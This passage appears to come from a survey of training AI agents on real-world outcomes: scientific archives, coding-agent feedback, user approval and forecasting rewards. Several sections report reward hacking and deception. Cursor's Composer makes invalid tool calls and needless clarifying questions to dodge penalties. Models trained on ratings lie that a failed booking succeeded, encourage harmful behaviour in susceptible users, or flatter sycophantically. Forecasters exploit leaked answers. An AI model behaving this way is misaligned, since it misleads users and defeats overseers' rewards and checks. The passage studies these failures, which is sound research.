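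The first archive, Cell Painting, holds microscope measurements of cells treated with different compounds. A rule selected 595 of 11,265 held-out compounds for two more measurements, based on one measurement of each. A selection counted as false if the extra measurements brought no worthwhile gain in reproducibility, and 206 of the 595 (34.6%) were false. Bi and colleagues had required the upper 95% confidence bound on this rate to stay below 35%, but it was 38.0%, so they kept the laboratory's existing plan.

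A somewhat larger archive would not have helped. If the true rate were 34.62%, the bound would fall below the limit only when

1.645 × √(0.3462 × 0.6538 / n) < 0.35 − 0.3462

which requires more than 42,000 chosen compounds, about 70 times as many.

A different rule, designed to maximize expected value, chose 96% of the compounds. Its average value was almost nine times as high, even after deducting a penalty for each extra measurement. An agent rewarded for value alone would learn to measure nearly everything. Bi and colleagues rejected this approach because they had also set a limit on wasted measurements, and no archive can supply such a limit.

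The second archive, LINCS-LJP, records gene activity in cells after treatment. A rule looked at the profile after 3 hours and decided whether a 24-hour profile was worth the cost. It said yes in all 860 final cases, with an average value of +0.043. However, the cases came from only 21 independent groups of treatments. Values could range over a width of 4, and a bound that uses only this range (Hoeffding's inequality) subtracts

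4 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 21)) ≈ 1.07

from the average. The lower bound is therefore about −1.03, so the data could not establish that the extra profiles were worth their cost. With this very cautious method, a positive bound would need about 13,000 groups. The share of false choices was 39.9%, with an upper bound of 66.1%. Bi and colleagues had twice relaxed their criteria during development, replacing confidence bounds with plain averages, though they fixed the final version before opening the last part of the data. The result favors taking the 24-hour profile every time, and it can't show that the rule knows when to skip one.

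In the third archive, CTRP, which records how cancer cells respond to drugs, the rule chose none of 254 groups. The held-out data showed that seven would have benefited from the larger set of tests on offer. The rule had given all seven a score of exactly zero, so the score clearly did not work in this archive.

### How accurate data can favor the wrong law

More data help less when they all come from the same narrow range. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, found an example in a simulated universe with invented physics. Two bodies of mass 1 at distance r attract each other with a force of

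1/r² + 0.05/r^3.5

Agents see how the bodies move and try to find the second term, a correction to the inverse-square law. One system of agents proposed a correction with exponent 3.4, close to the truth, and a single agent proposed 3. On held-out orbits with distances between 1 and 1.41, the correction with exponent 3 removed 18.4% of the error left by the inverse-square law, compared with 17.2% for 3.4. The exponent that best fitted these data was about 2.95, even though nobody had tampered with anything and the simulator had recorded the motion correctly.

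The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart over such a short range, because a fit can also adjust the size of the correction. Multiplying 1/r³ by 0.914 brings it close to 1/r^3.5:

| Distance r | 1/r^3.5 | 0.914/r³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.31 | 7.31 | −35% |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.914 | −9% |
| 1.2 | 0.528 | 0.529 | 0% |
| 1.41 | 0.300 | 0.326 | +9% |
| 3.0 | 0.0214 | 0.0339 | +58% |

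Since the correction has a coefficient of 0.05, the two versions of the force differ by at most 0.0043 within the observed range. The universe also contains a weak repulsion that neither version includes. It equals 0.02 × (1 − cos 0.7r)/r², which is 0.0047 at distance 1 and 0.0045 at distance 1.41. This repulsion is as large as the maximum difference between the two versions, so it can easily determine which of them fits better.

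Widening the range of distances did not automatically fix the problem. With distances from 0.90 to 2.32, the exponents that fitted almost as well as the best one ran from 2.05 to 2.40, which excludes the true value. Adding experiments in which the bodies fall straight toward each other moved the range of exponents to 3.15–5.50. This ruled out 3 and allowed 3.5, but also much steeper laws.

If a developer hides a random part of an archive for scoring, the hidden data cover the same range as the visible data, so a law that fails outside that range can still earn full reward. The developer can instead hide one end of the range, such as the closest orbits, but only if somebody recorded them.

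Some questions can't be answered with the kind of data available. In one circuit equation that Shetty and Braga-Neto examined, three constants appear only in two combinations. Two versions with different constants gave predictions that matched to within 5 parts in 10¹⁴ from every starting point tried. They also audited DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents explain simulated worlds. In two of its worlds, the rubric gives top marks for naming a "fractional operator" instead of a power law, although both predict identical forces. All 15 of the models' results with accurate trajectories in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where experiments could settle the question.

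### Remembered answers and faulty records

A language model's training text may include much of the public discussion about a public dataset. SciDisco's audits compared its training tasks with benchmarks, but not with Qwen3's pretraining text. If a model has learned from such text which variable matters in a well-known dataset, it can test that variable first. It still has to run the analysis to earn credit, which limits the benefit. In ScienceIDE, a model may have seen the undamaged version of a public program. Forecasting questions have a similar problem when the answer is already online.

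The archive can also be wrong. Bi and colleagues describe a correction to a report on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes materials. The correction removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake and changed "novel" materials to "inorganic" materials in the title. A manual reanalysis of the X-ray measurements confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. An agent trained on the original record would have learned from four inconclusive results recorded as successes.

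Researchers also have to decide how to score missing outcomes. Technical failures left 263 of the 11,265 Cell Painting compounds without an outcome, and Bi and colleagues assigned each of these the worst possible value. Dropping them could have inflated the score of a rule that tends to pick compounds whose measurements fail.

### Repeated scoring against the same hidden data

A hidden split becomes a less reliable test as an agent learns from its scores. Suppose the split contains 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an agent submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The sets will score about 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the luckiest will score about 55%. The agent can do much better by reversing the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote on each case. The sets now average about 51.3%, and their majority vote gets about 79% of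 the hidden cases right. On new cases, the vote would still be right half the time.

Reinforcement learning makes such queries during normal training, since every scored attempt reveals something about the hidden data. If the split is fixed, the same rows favor the same wrong answers every time, much as a biased judge would. Training on many datasets weakens this effect because each dataset receives fewer queries. GRACE-DS scores the hidden test only once per attempt, which protects a comparison between finished agents, but thousands of training attempts on the same task would remove that protection.

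### Procedures that leave no trace in the result

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) argues for study contracts, which are plans that a person approves before the work starts. A contract fixes the data, the comparisons, the expected runs and the changes that the agent may make along the way. A program then compares the record of what ran with the contract. The paper gives the example of a plan that calls for 24 runs of an experiment, four of which crash, and a report that describes only the other 20. Those 20 results may be consistent with one another, and a reader who never saw the plan has no reason to ask about the rest.

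As with the backup log, the finished study alone can't show whether a missing file is a fault. That depends on whether the plan required the file.

Waks and Glocker tested this with eight pairs of studies, one sound and one with a planted fault, and 18 language-model judges that did not have the approved plans. Six of the faults left a contradiction or a visible gap in the files, such as unequal budgets for two methods, and 16 to 18 judges caught each one. Only two judges caught a missing description of the data split, and only one caught a missing results file. A program with the approved plans caught all eight faults. The comparison favors the program, because Waks and Glocker wrote the cases and gave it the right rule for each fault. The judges could also abstain, and none of them declared a faulty study sound.

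SciDisco avoids part of this problem by recording every turn. It still depends on the record coming from a source the agent can't rewrite, and a contract has the same weakness.

### Simulated laboratories

An archive contains only the experiments that somebody chose to run, whereas in a simulated laboratory the agent can choose its own experiments and the developer knows the exact answer. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) contains 27 families of such tasks, from finding a counterfeit coin to chemistry and physics simulations. The agent runs experiments within a budget and commits to an answer, which a program checks against the hidden correct answer.

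Lorup includes a difficulty level only if it passes a test on 64 trial instances. A program that reasons ideally must solve at least 75% of them, the best simple strategy that skips the reasoning can solve at most 25%, and each known shortcut can solve at most 35%. A filter also rejects instances in which the allowed experiments can't distinguish the possible answers, the fault that Shetty and Braga-Neto found in DiscoverPhysics. Archives rarely allow this kind of screening because nobody knows the true answer independently of the data.

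Simulation also reduces the problem of memorized answers. A program generates new instances for training, while the final test instances depend on a private key. Lorup also excluded famous puzzles. However, one model's results on the final instances influenced the design of the harder levels, so those instances are not entirely fresh.

In a separate study with two families of laboratory tasks, Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. In a single run, the model's success rate on new instances of the replication family rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the trained model reached 60.5%, compared with 84.9% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger general model with a larger reasoning budget. Training within the main suite gave a much smaller gain, from 9.0% to 14.8%, and part of that gain came from the model learning to format its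 actions correctly.

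## Merged code and user reactions as feedback from deployed agents

In a simulated laboratory, the developer knows the right answer before the agent starts, but nobody knows it when a coding agent works for customers. The developer can only watch what people do with the agent's changes to their programs. These reactions reflect things that no test checks, such as whether anybody wanted a change, but they are often hard to interpret.

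### What a coding agent leaves behind

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reviews and then either merges into the shared code or leaves out. An agent's work can leave several traces:

| Trace | When it appears | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody merges the pull request | After review, if ever | A person may have repaired the code first. A good change may wait because the reviewer is busy or the plan has changed |
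| The agent's lines are still there | At the merge, or after a fixed time | Code that nobody uses also survives, and good code disappears when a team drops a feature |
| The user sends a correction | Often within the hour | The user may have changed their mind |
| The user does not reply | Only once the developer stops waiting | The user may be satisfied, or may have given up |

Merges are also too common to distinguish good changes from mediocre ones. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, a coding agent, 83.8% of which maintainers merged. It notes that nobody had established whether such changes maintain a project's quality over months.

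Acceptance depends on the user as well as the code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a study of its users in which the acceptance rate for agent edits rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience.

Developers who want a label for every suggestion also have to decide how to label the ones users don't respond to. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live use, the editor records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore records a rejection even when the suggestion is good and the programmer needs 11 seconds to read it.

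One way around the missing labels is to turn finished work into new tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk for the training-tools company Prime Intellect, Brown (2026) suggests removing the code from a completed pull request, keeping its tests, and asking a model to restore the code. The tests provide a quick check, but only of what they cover.

### Predicting the missing labels

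Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to learn from the traces themselves in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They took 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a coding agent that some of the researchers develop, and cut them into 151,837 segments. A segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares it has finished.

They used two outcome labels. The merge label is the same for every segment that contributed to a pull request, even if a later segment overwrote the work of an earlier one. The survival label is specific to each segment:

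survival = (the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines the segment added or modified)

Survival is the share of the agent's lines that remain unchanged at the merge, so if the agent writes 100 lines and the user rewrites 30, survival is 0.7. A bug found a month later doesn't change that number. Cursor's *continually improving agent harness* describes a similar measure, Keep Rate, that checks the user's code again after fixed intervals. Both measures can miss good work that consists of deleting lines.

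Only 6% of the segments had a merge label, and only 4% had a survival label. To make use of the rest, Wang, Chen and colleagues wrote a rubric of 24 features that an outsider can recognize from a segment's record. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behavior, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's follow-up, including its mood and whether the user asks the agent to undo the work. The last two are technical failures. OpenAI's o3 labeled these features in every segment without seeing the outcome. The researchers then trained a critic, a model with 4 billion parameters, to read a segment and predict its features and, where a label existed, its outcome.

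In the earlier experiments, the reward was the share of rubric criteria met. Here the rubric helps a small model, the critic, learn to interpret the record, and the critic is trained on real outcomes to recognize success. Errors by o3 can still affect the critic because it learns both tasks together.

On two benchmarks where tests decide success, faults such as incomplete work or insufficient testing were associated with success rates 15 to 21 percentage points lower. They were less strongly associated with whether code was merged or survived. A request to undo the work was associated with a 13-point drop in survival, which is expected because undoing the work removes code.

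### Merge labels, survival labels and features

The researchers measured each critic's AUC, the probability that it gives a random successful segment a higher score than a random unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.50. They also let the critics choose among eight attempts at problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs with tests. The selection results cover the 148 of 500 problems on which some attempts passed and others failed:

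| Training data | AUC, merge | AUC, survival | Selection, merge critic | Selection, survival critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Also real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Also real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| None (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues prefer survival labels, mainly because of the difference between 0.69 and 0.58. They suggest that survival captures partial success and depends less on things like whether a reviewer is available.

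The evidence for this is thin. Each critic predicts its own label, so survival may be easier to predict without being a better measure of quality. The two labels did almost equally well when the critics learned from outcomes without the features. The 0.69 also comes from a critic trained on a label that counted a segment as successful only if every line survived. Counting a segment as successful if at least half its lines survived gave 0.54, and predicting the exact fraction gave 0.51. If survival's advantage came from measuring partial success, predicting the exact fraction should have done best.

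The features mattered more than the choice of label for choosing among attempts. They raised the merge critic's result by 15.0 points and the survival critic's by 10.2, while the two critics with features differed by only two or three problems. The best critic beat random choice by 15.9 points on the 148 problems, or about 4.7 points over the whole benchmark.

The features also made the critic's performance depend less on which agent produced the attempts. When choosing among four attempts, the survival critic without features beat random choice by 7.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random for Claude Opus 4.5. With features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 2.6 points for Opus 4.5.

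### From benchmarks to real work and back

A critic trained only on benchmark attempts predicted neither merges nor code survival better than chance. Its small training set of 4,238 attempts may be part of the reason, but about 4,300 survival labels from real use were enough to raise the AUC to 0.65. Passing tests and producing code that people keep therefore seem to be quite different things.

The same critic also chose badly on SWE-bench, although its AUC there was 0.59. This may be because AUC compares attempts at different problems, so a critic can score well by recognizing easy problems. Recognizing easy problems doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

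Critics with real-world training did much better on SWE-bench, though they were also trained on the benchmark attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report a gain of 17.7 points from stopping at the first attempt that scored above 0.5, which took 1.35 attempts on average. However, they report a gain of 12.9 points from the same procedure with the benchmark-only critic, even though its picks among eight attempts were 12.3 points worse than random. This makes the early-stopping gains hard to interpret.

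Finally, they fine-tuned a coding model on three equal-sized sets of segments. The model had solved 233 of the 500 SWE-bench problems before this training. It solved 231 after training on random segments, 239 after training on segments the critic rated highly, and 252 after training on segments whose code had survived completely. The six-problem gain from the critic's segments could be due to chance. Selecting segments by real outcomes produced better training examples than selecting them by predicted outcomes, but the code survived completely in only 3,673 segments.

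None of these experiments used the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning, which would have put much more pressure on its errors.

### A learned reward that outperformed human-written scripts

On some computer tasks, developers can write a script that checks the result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *RLAnything* that a learned reward could train an agent better than such scripts. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and a script checks the final state, for instance whether a new spreadsheet contains the right totals.

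One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model learned to act, and another learned to judge each step as good (+1) or bad (−1). If O is the script's verdict on the whole attempt (+1 for a pass, −1 for a failure) and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are three judgments of a step, the reward for the step is

R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3

Suppose an attempt fails, and the judge rates one of its steps as good in two of three judgments. Then R = −1 + 1/3 ≈ −0.67. The judge's own reward for each judgment is R × S, so the two favorable judgments get −0.67 and the unfavorable one gets +0.67. The judgments can at most cancel the script's result. The judge is therefore trained to favor steps that tend to appear in attempts the script passes.

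Using this combined reward along with a judge that kept learning and tasks that adjusted to the agent's ability raised success from 40.4% to 52.1% on familiar types of task and from 16.1% to 21.3% on new ones. In a separate comparison, an agent trained only on the improved judge's step scores did better than one trained only on the scripts' verdicts.

This is probably because the scripts give too little information. A script gives one result for an attempt of up to 30 steps. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the agent learns nothing from their equal rewards, but judgments of individual steps can still differ. The trained judge predicted outcomes with only 60.4% accuracy, but it agreed with a larger model's assessment of individual steps 91.3% of the time.

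The judge had learned from the scripts' verdicts, and the final test also used scripts, so the comparison does not show that scripts are wrong or unnecessary.

It also shows little about gaming. The scripts' scores rose, so the agent was not merely learning to get high scores from the judge. But as with any fixed verifier, training and testing against the same scripts cannot reveal final states that the scripts wrongly accept. Wang, Xie and colleagues report no search for such cases. They also do not show whether an agent would eventually exploit a judge that had stopped learning, as happened with the frozen scorer for Python programs.

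### Training Composer on its users' reactions

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, directly on what its customers do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process in an undated post that AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) discussed in March 2026:

1. Users work with the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the users' reactions into rewards.
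3. It updates the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites to catch regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

One round of training takes about five hours, so the rewards reflect the behavior of the version in training or one very close to it. The main attraction of using real users' reactions is that Cursor can simulate a computer much more accurately than it can simulate the person using it.

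In a comparison run on live users, training raised the measure of agent edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and lowered the measure of dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The post doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error or the full reward formula. If the reward included these two measures, the comparison mainly shows that training improved what it was optimizing.

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls, such as badly formed commands to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it was likely to fail. A discarded example can't directly reinforce invalid calls, but they can still become more likely if valid attempts at a hard task keep getting negative weights. The valid attempts then become less probable, and invalid calls take up some of the lost probability. Cursor fixed this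 by counting invalid calls as failures. Bi and colleagues similarly gave compounds with missing measurements the worst possible value.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. If a risky edit has an expected reward of −0.2 and a question has a reward of 0, asking has the higher expected reward even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward function.

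In both cases Composer raised its score by preventing a bad outcome from being recorded, without improving its code. The broken calls come close to tampering because they removed attempts from the training data. The questions exploited a flaw in the reward, though each one could look polite on its own.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people who need to get work done object when the model fails them, so each hack serves as a bug report. Their example of unnecessary questions only partly supports this, since they credit monitoring, rather than complaints, with catching the problem. They also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, which is true, but the reward didn't do so in either of their examples.

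### When the outcome is approval

A programmer can run the code before reacting to it, but a user in ordinary conversation may react only to how the answer feels, which the model can influence directly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

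In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a few gave them when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when these susceptible users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behavior, while treating everyone else properly.

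A simplified calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose ordinary users give 1 for sound advice and 0 for encouragement, and susceptible users do the opposite:

- Sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 0.02.
- Encouragement for susceptible users only earns 1.00.

A rise in the average from 0.98 to 1.00 is easy to overlook, even though every susceptible user now gets harmful advice. The models trained with 2% susceptible users also scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

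Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this behavior in two ways. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about the booking to subtler attempts to discourage the user. The main limitation is that language models played all the users, with instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are.

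In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

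Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. The user test measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

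Meta ran a more controlled experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the team trained a reward model to predict them. It then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed in how much this prediction counted, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

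| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after a user's greeting. Per 100,000 messages, the strongest version gained about 28 hearts and produced about 2,080 more messages with "bye". The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

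Han and colleagues chose heart reactions partly because users who gave more of them early on were more likely to keep using the chatbot. That correlation came from conversations with models that had not been trained to collect hearts. The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when the response also scores well for helpfulness, which should still allow the chatbot to say goodbye at the end of a conversation.

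Neither company describes its model singling out susceptible users. Both relied heavily on averages, in which such targeting would be hard to see.

It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows open models through every stage of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before the stage that uses human preferences, while the model learns from general text and example responses. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results. One group found sycophancy in models trained only on general text, but a later check of OpenAI's models did not confirm this. Other researchers found that preference data reward some forms of sycophancy.

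The experiment by Williams and colleagues fits a mixed explanation. Their model already agreed with users' political opinions to a considerable degree before training on ratings, and training made it agree more. But the model almost never lied about a failed booking until the ratings rewarded lying.

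## Forecasts scored by later events

A chatbot can earn better ratings by flattering its raters, but an agent that forecasts an election usually can't influence the result it is scored against. The agent can still score well without forecasting well, for instance if it is tested after the election and finds a web page updated since then.

### From a resolved question to a reward

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a source that decides the answer. Once the source has given an answer, the question has resolved. Waiting for new events takes weeks or months, so most developers train on questions that have already resolved:

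1. The developer picks a date before the question resolved and collects news published before that date.
2. The model reads the question and the news and states a probability p that the event will happen. Its own training text should also end before that date.
3. A program looks up the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and computes the reward.

This resembles hiding part of a scientific dataset, except that the hidden part is whatever came later.

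The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, (p − y)². Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The expected penalties for stating 0.7 and 1.0 are

p = 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

p = 1.0: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

If an event has a true chance q, a forecast of p has an expected squared-error penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on the event, and the second is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the honest probability gives the best expected result. The absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 or 0) is not strictly proper. When the true chance is 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.0, so it rewards exaggeration.

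The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic reports that training was more stable with the Brier score, possibly because that score is bounded.

Honest forecasts score better only on average. In the example, a forecast of 1.0 gets the better score 70% of the time. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* compares this to ordinary language-model training, where a model that predicts the next word well is sometimes penalized because the text contains a typo. Over many examples, such accidents average out.

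### Training a forecaster on Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They later added roughly 100,000 automatically generated questions. They trained it on each question once, in chronological order, with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. Training on the questions more than once made the model memorize the outcomes.

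The researchers first tried GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation of the rewards can undo the Brier score's incentive for honesty. Suppose that half the forecasts for the 70% event say 0.7 and the other half say 1.0. The forecasts of 1.0 then get these weights:

| Outcome | Chance | Weight without division | Weight with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.045 | +1 |
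| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.255 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.045 | +0.4 |

Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. A bad miss then counts no more than a hit, so training favors certainty. Without the division, one bad miss outweighs several small gains, and training discourages exaggerated forecasts. In the experiment, 39.3% of the standard GRPO model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without the division.

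Their best model used ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline and does not divide. They also penalized gibberish and unexplained answers. They tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training question had resolved:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
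| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten equal groups and compared the stated probabilities in each group with how often the events happened. If a group's forecasts are about 80% and the events happen 70% of the time, the group's error is 0.10.

The trained model was clearly better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, but only slightly more accurate. The version trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199, so the lead over o1 depended largely on the extra questions and on combining forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that the result suggests, but does not establish, that a good reward can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

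Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one share on every question, with a cent added for costs. The trained model made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. A forecaster can make money even when it is less accurate than the market. If the market price implies a 50% chance, the model predicts 90%, and the true chance is 60%, the model is further off, but buying still makes money on average. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. The untrained model also made money. Bets this small don't show how larger bets would move prices.

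### Results in 2026

Later researchers let the agent look for its own evidence. In *AlphaBet* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The agent forecast most events at several dates and searched a news archive limited to articles available by the forecast date. Training lowered its Brier score on 230 new events from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. These scores add up the errors over all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with those of Turtel and colleagues. According to *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which describes the training environment, assigning equal probabilities to K answers scores 1 − 1/K, or 0.8 for five answers.

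Ye and colleagues then measured finding evidence and using it separately. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored 0.058 to 0.060 better. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Training on outcomes had therefore mainly taught the model to state better probabilities. Ye and colleagues also confirmed that GRPO's division makes probabilities worse while barely changing which answer the model considers most likely.

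Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter open model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on questions from a 2025 tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where forecasting 50% on every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. It finished slightly ahead of the best general models in the comparison. However, the training questions ran to December 2025, and the test questions came from the second quarter of that year. A training question about the autumn can reveal what happened in the spring, and Mantic's post doesn't describe a safeguard against this.

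Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue against outcome rewards altogether. They reviewed 150 forecasting attempts on 30 questions and found that attempts with faulty reasoning were right about as often as sound ones. They therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a rubric that scores searching, evidence and reasoning without using the outcome, and used real outcomes only in the final test. On 126 Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.162 to 0.147, the best of the agents tested but worse than the market's 0.134.

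Training on a rubric can therefore improve forecasts, at least on a small test. The experiments don't include a model trained on outcomes, so they can't show which reward works better. The gain also depended on the setup. With a different training algorithm, the score reached only 0.160, and when the agent couldn't condense its findings into notes as it worked, one rubric-trained model made worse forecasts than it had before training.

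The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best people. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). These contests don't show how much training on outcomes contributed, because many of the leading systems combine general models with research tools.

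### Later information in old questions

Developers who test on past events usually restrict a search engine to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports that Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after that date for 71% of 393 questions, and a page that gave away the answer for 41%. Some pages had an old date but new text, and others showed links to recent stories. A forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.24 using leak-free pages and 0.10 using pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it.

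Even a correctly dated page can leak information, because later events influence which pages a search engine ranks highly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the top results of a search for "Yamal" limited to early 2022 included a fan forum's discussion of a 14-year-old footballer who became famous only later.

Better filters reduce leakage. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37% of 10,000 search results still leaked after filtering. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 50 such results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak.

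The model's training text may also have included the outcome. In 2024, FiveThirtyNine's developers said that their AI forecaster beat the human crowd on questions from after October 2023, when they believed its training data ended. But the underlying model seemed to have information about a November 2023 earthquake, and the forecaster did substantially worse than the crowd on later questions, as *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) recounts.

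Leaked results make a test too easy, and in training they also teach an agent to look for leaks rather than to forecast, because an agent that finds one can state a probability near 0 or 1 and get almost the full reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, with about 2,000 new ones each day. It stores the agent's forecasts and computes the rewards once the events have happened.

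### Which questions get an answer, and when

Using only resolved questions can give away the answer. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects questions like "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" The only ones already resolved are about companies that went bankrupt, so the answer is always yes. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed. Questions written from news reports carry a similar risk, because the writer already knows which unlikely events happened. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated from news made a model worse, while training on a carefully filtered set helped.

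A question's wording can also make the official answer differ from what people meant. One of Turtel and colleagues' questions was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and somebody has to decide whether "Ukrainian" counts. A proper score rewards a model for giving its honest probability of the recorded answer, so if 5% of answers are recorded wrongly, the model learns to say 93% for an event with a 98% chance. Questions can also resolve late. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) relays a *Wired* report about election markets that stayed open after the races were over. Forecasts made in that period may only repeat the news.

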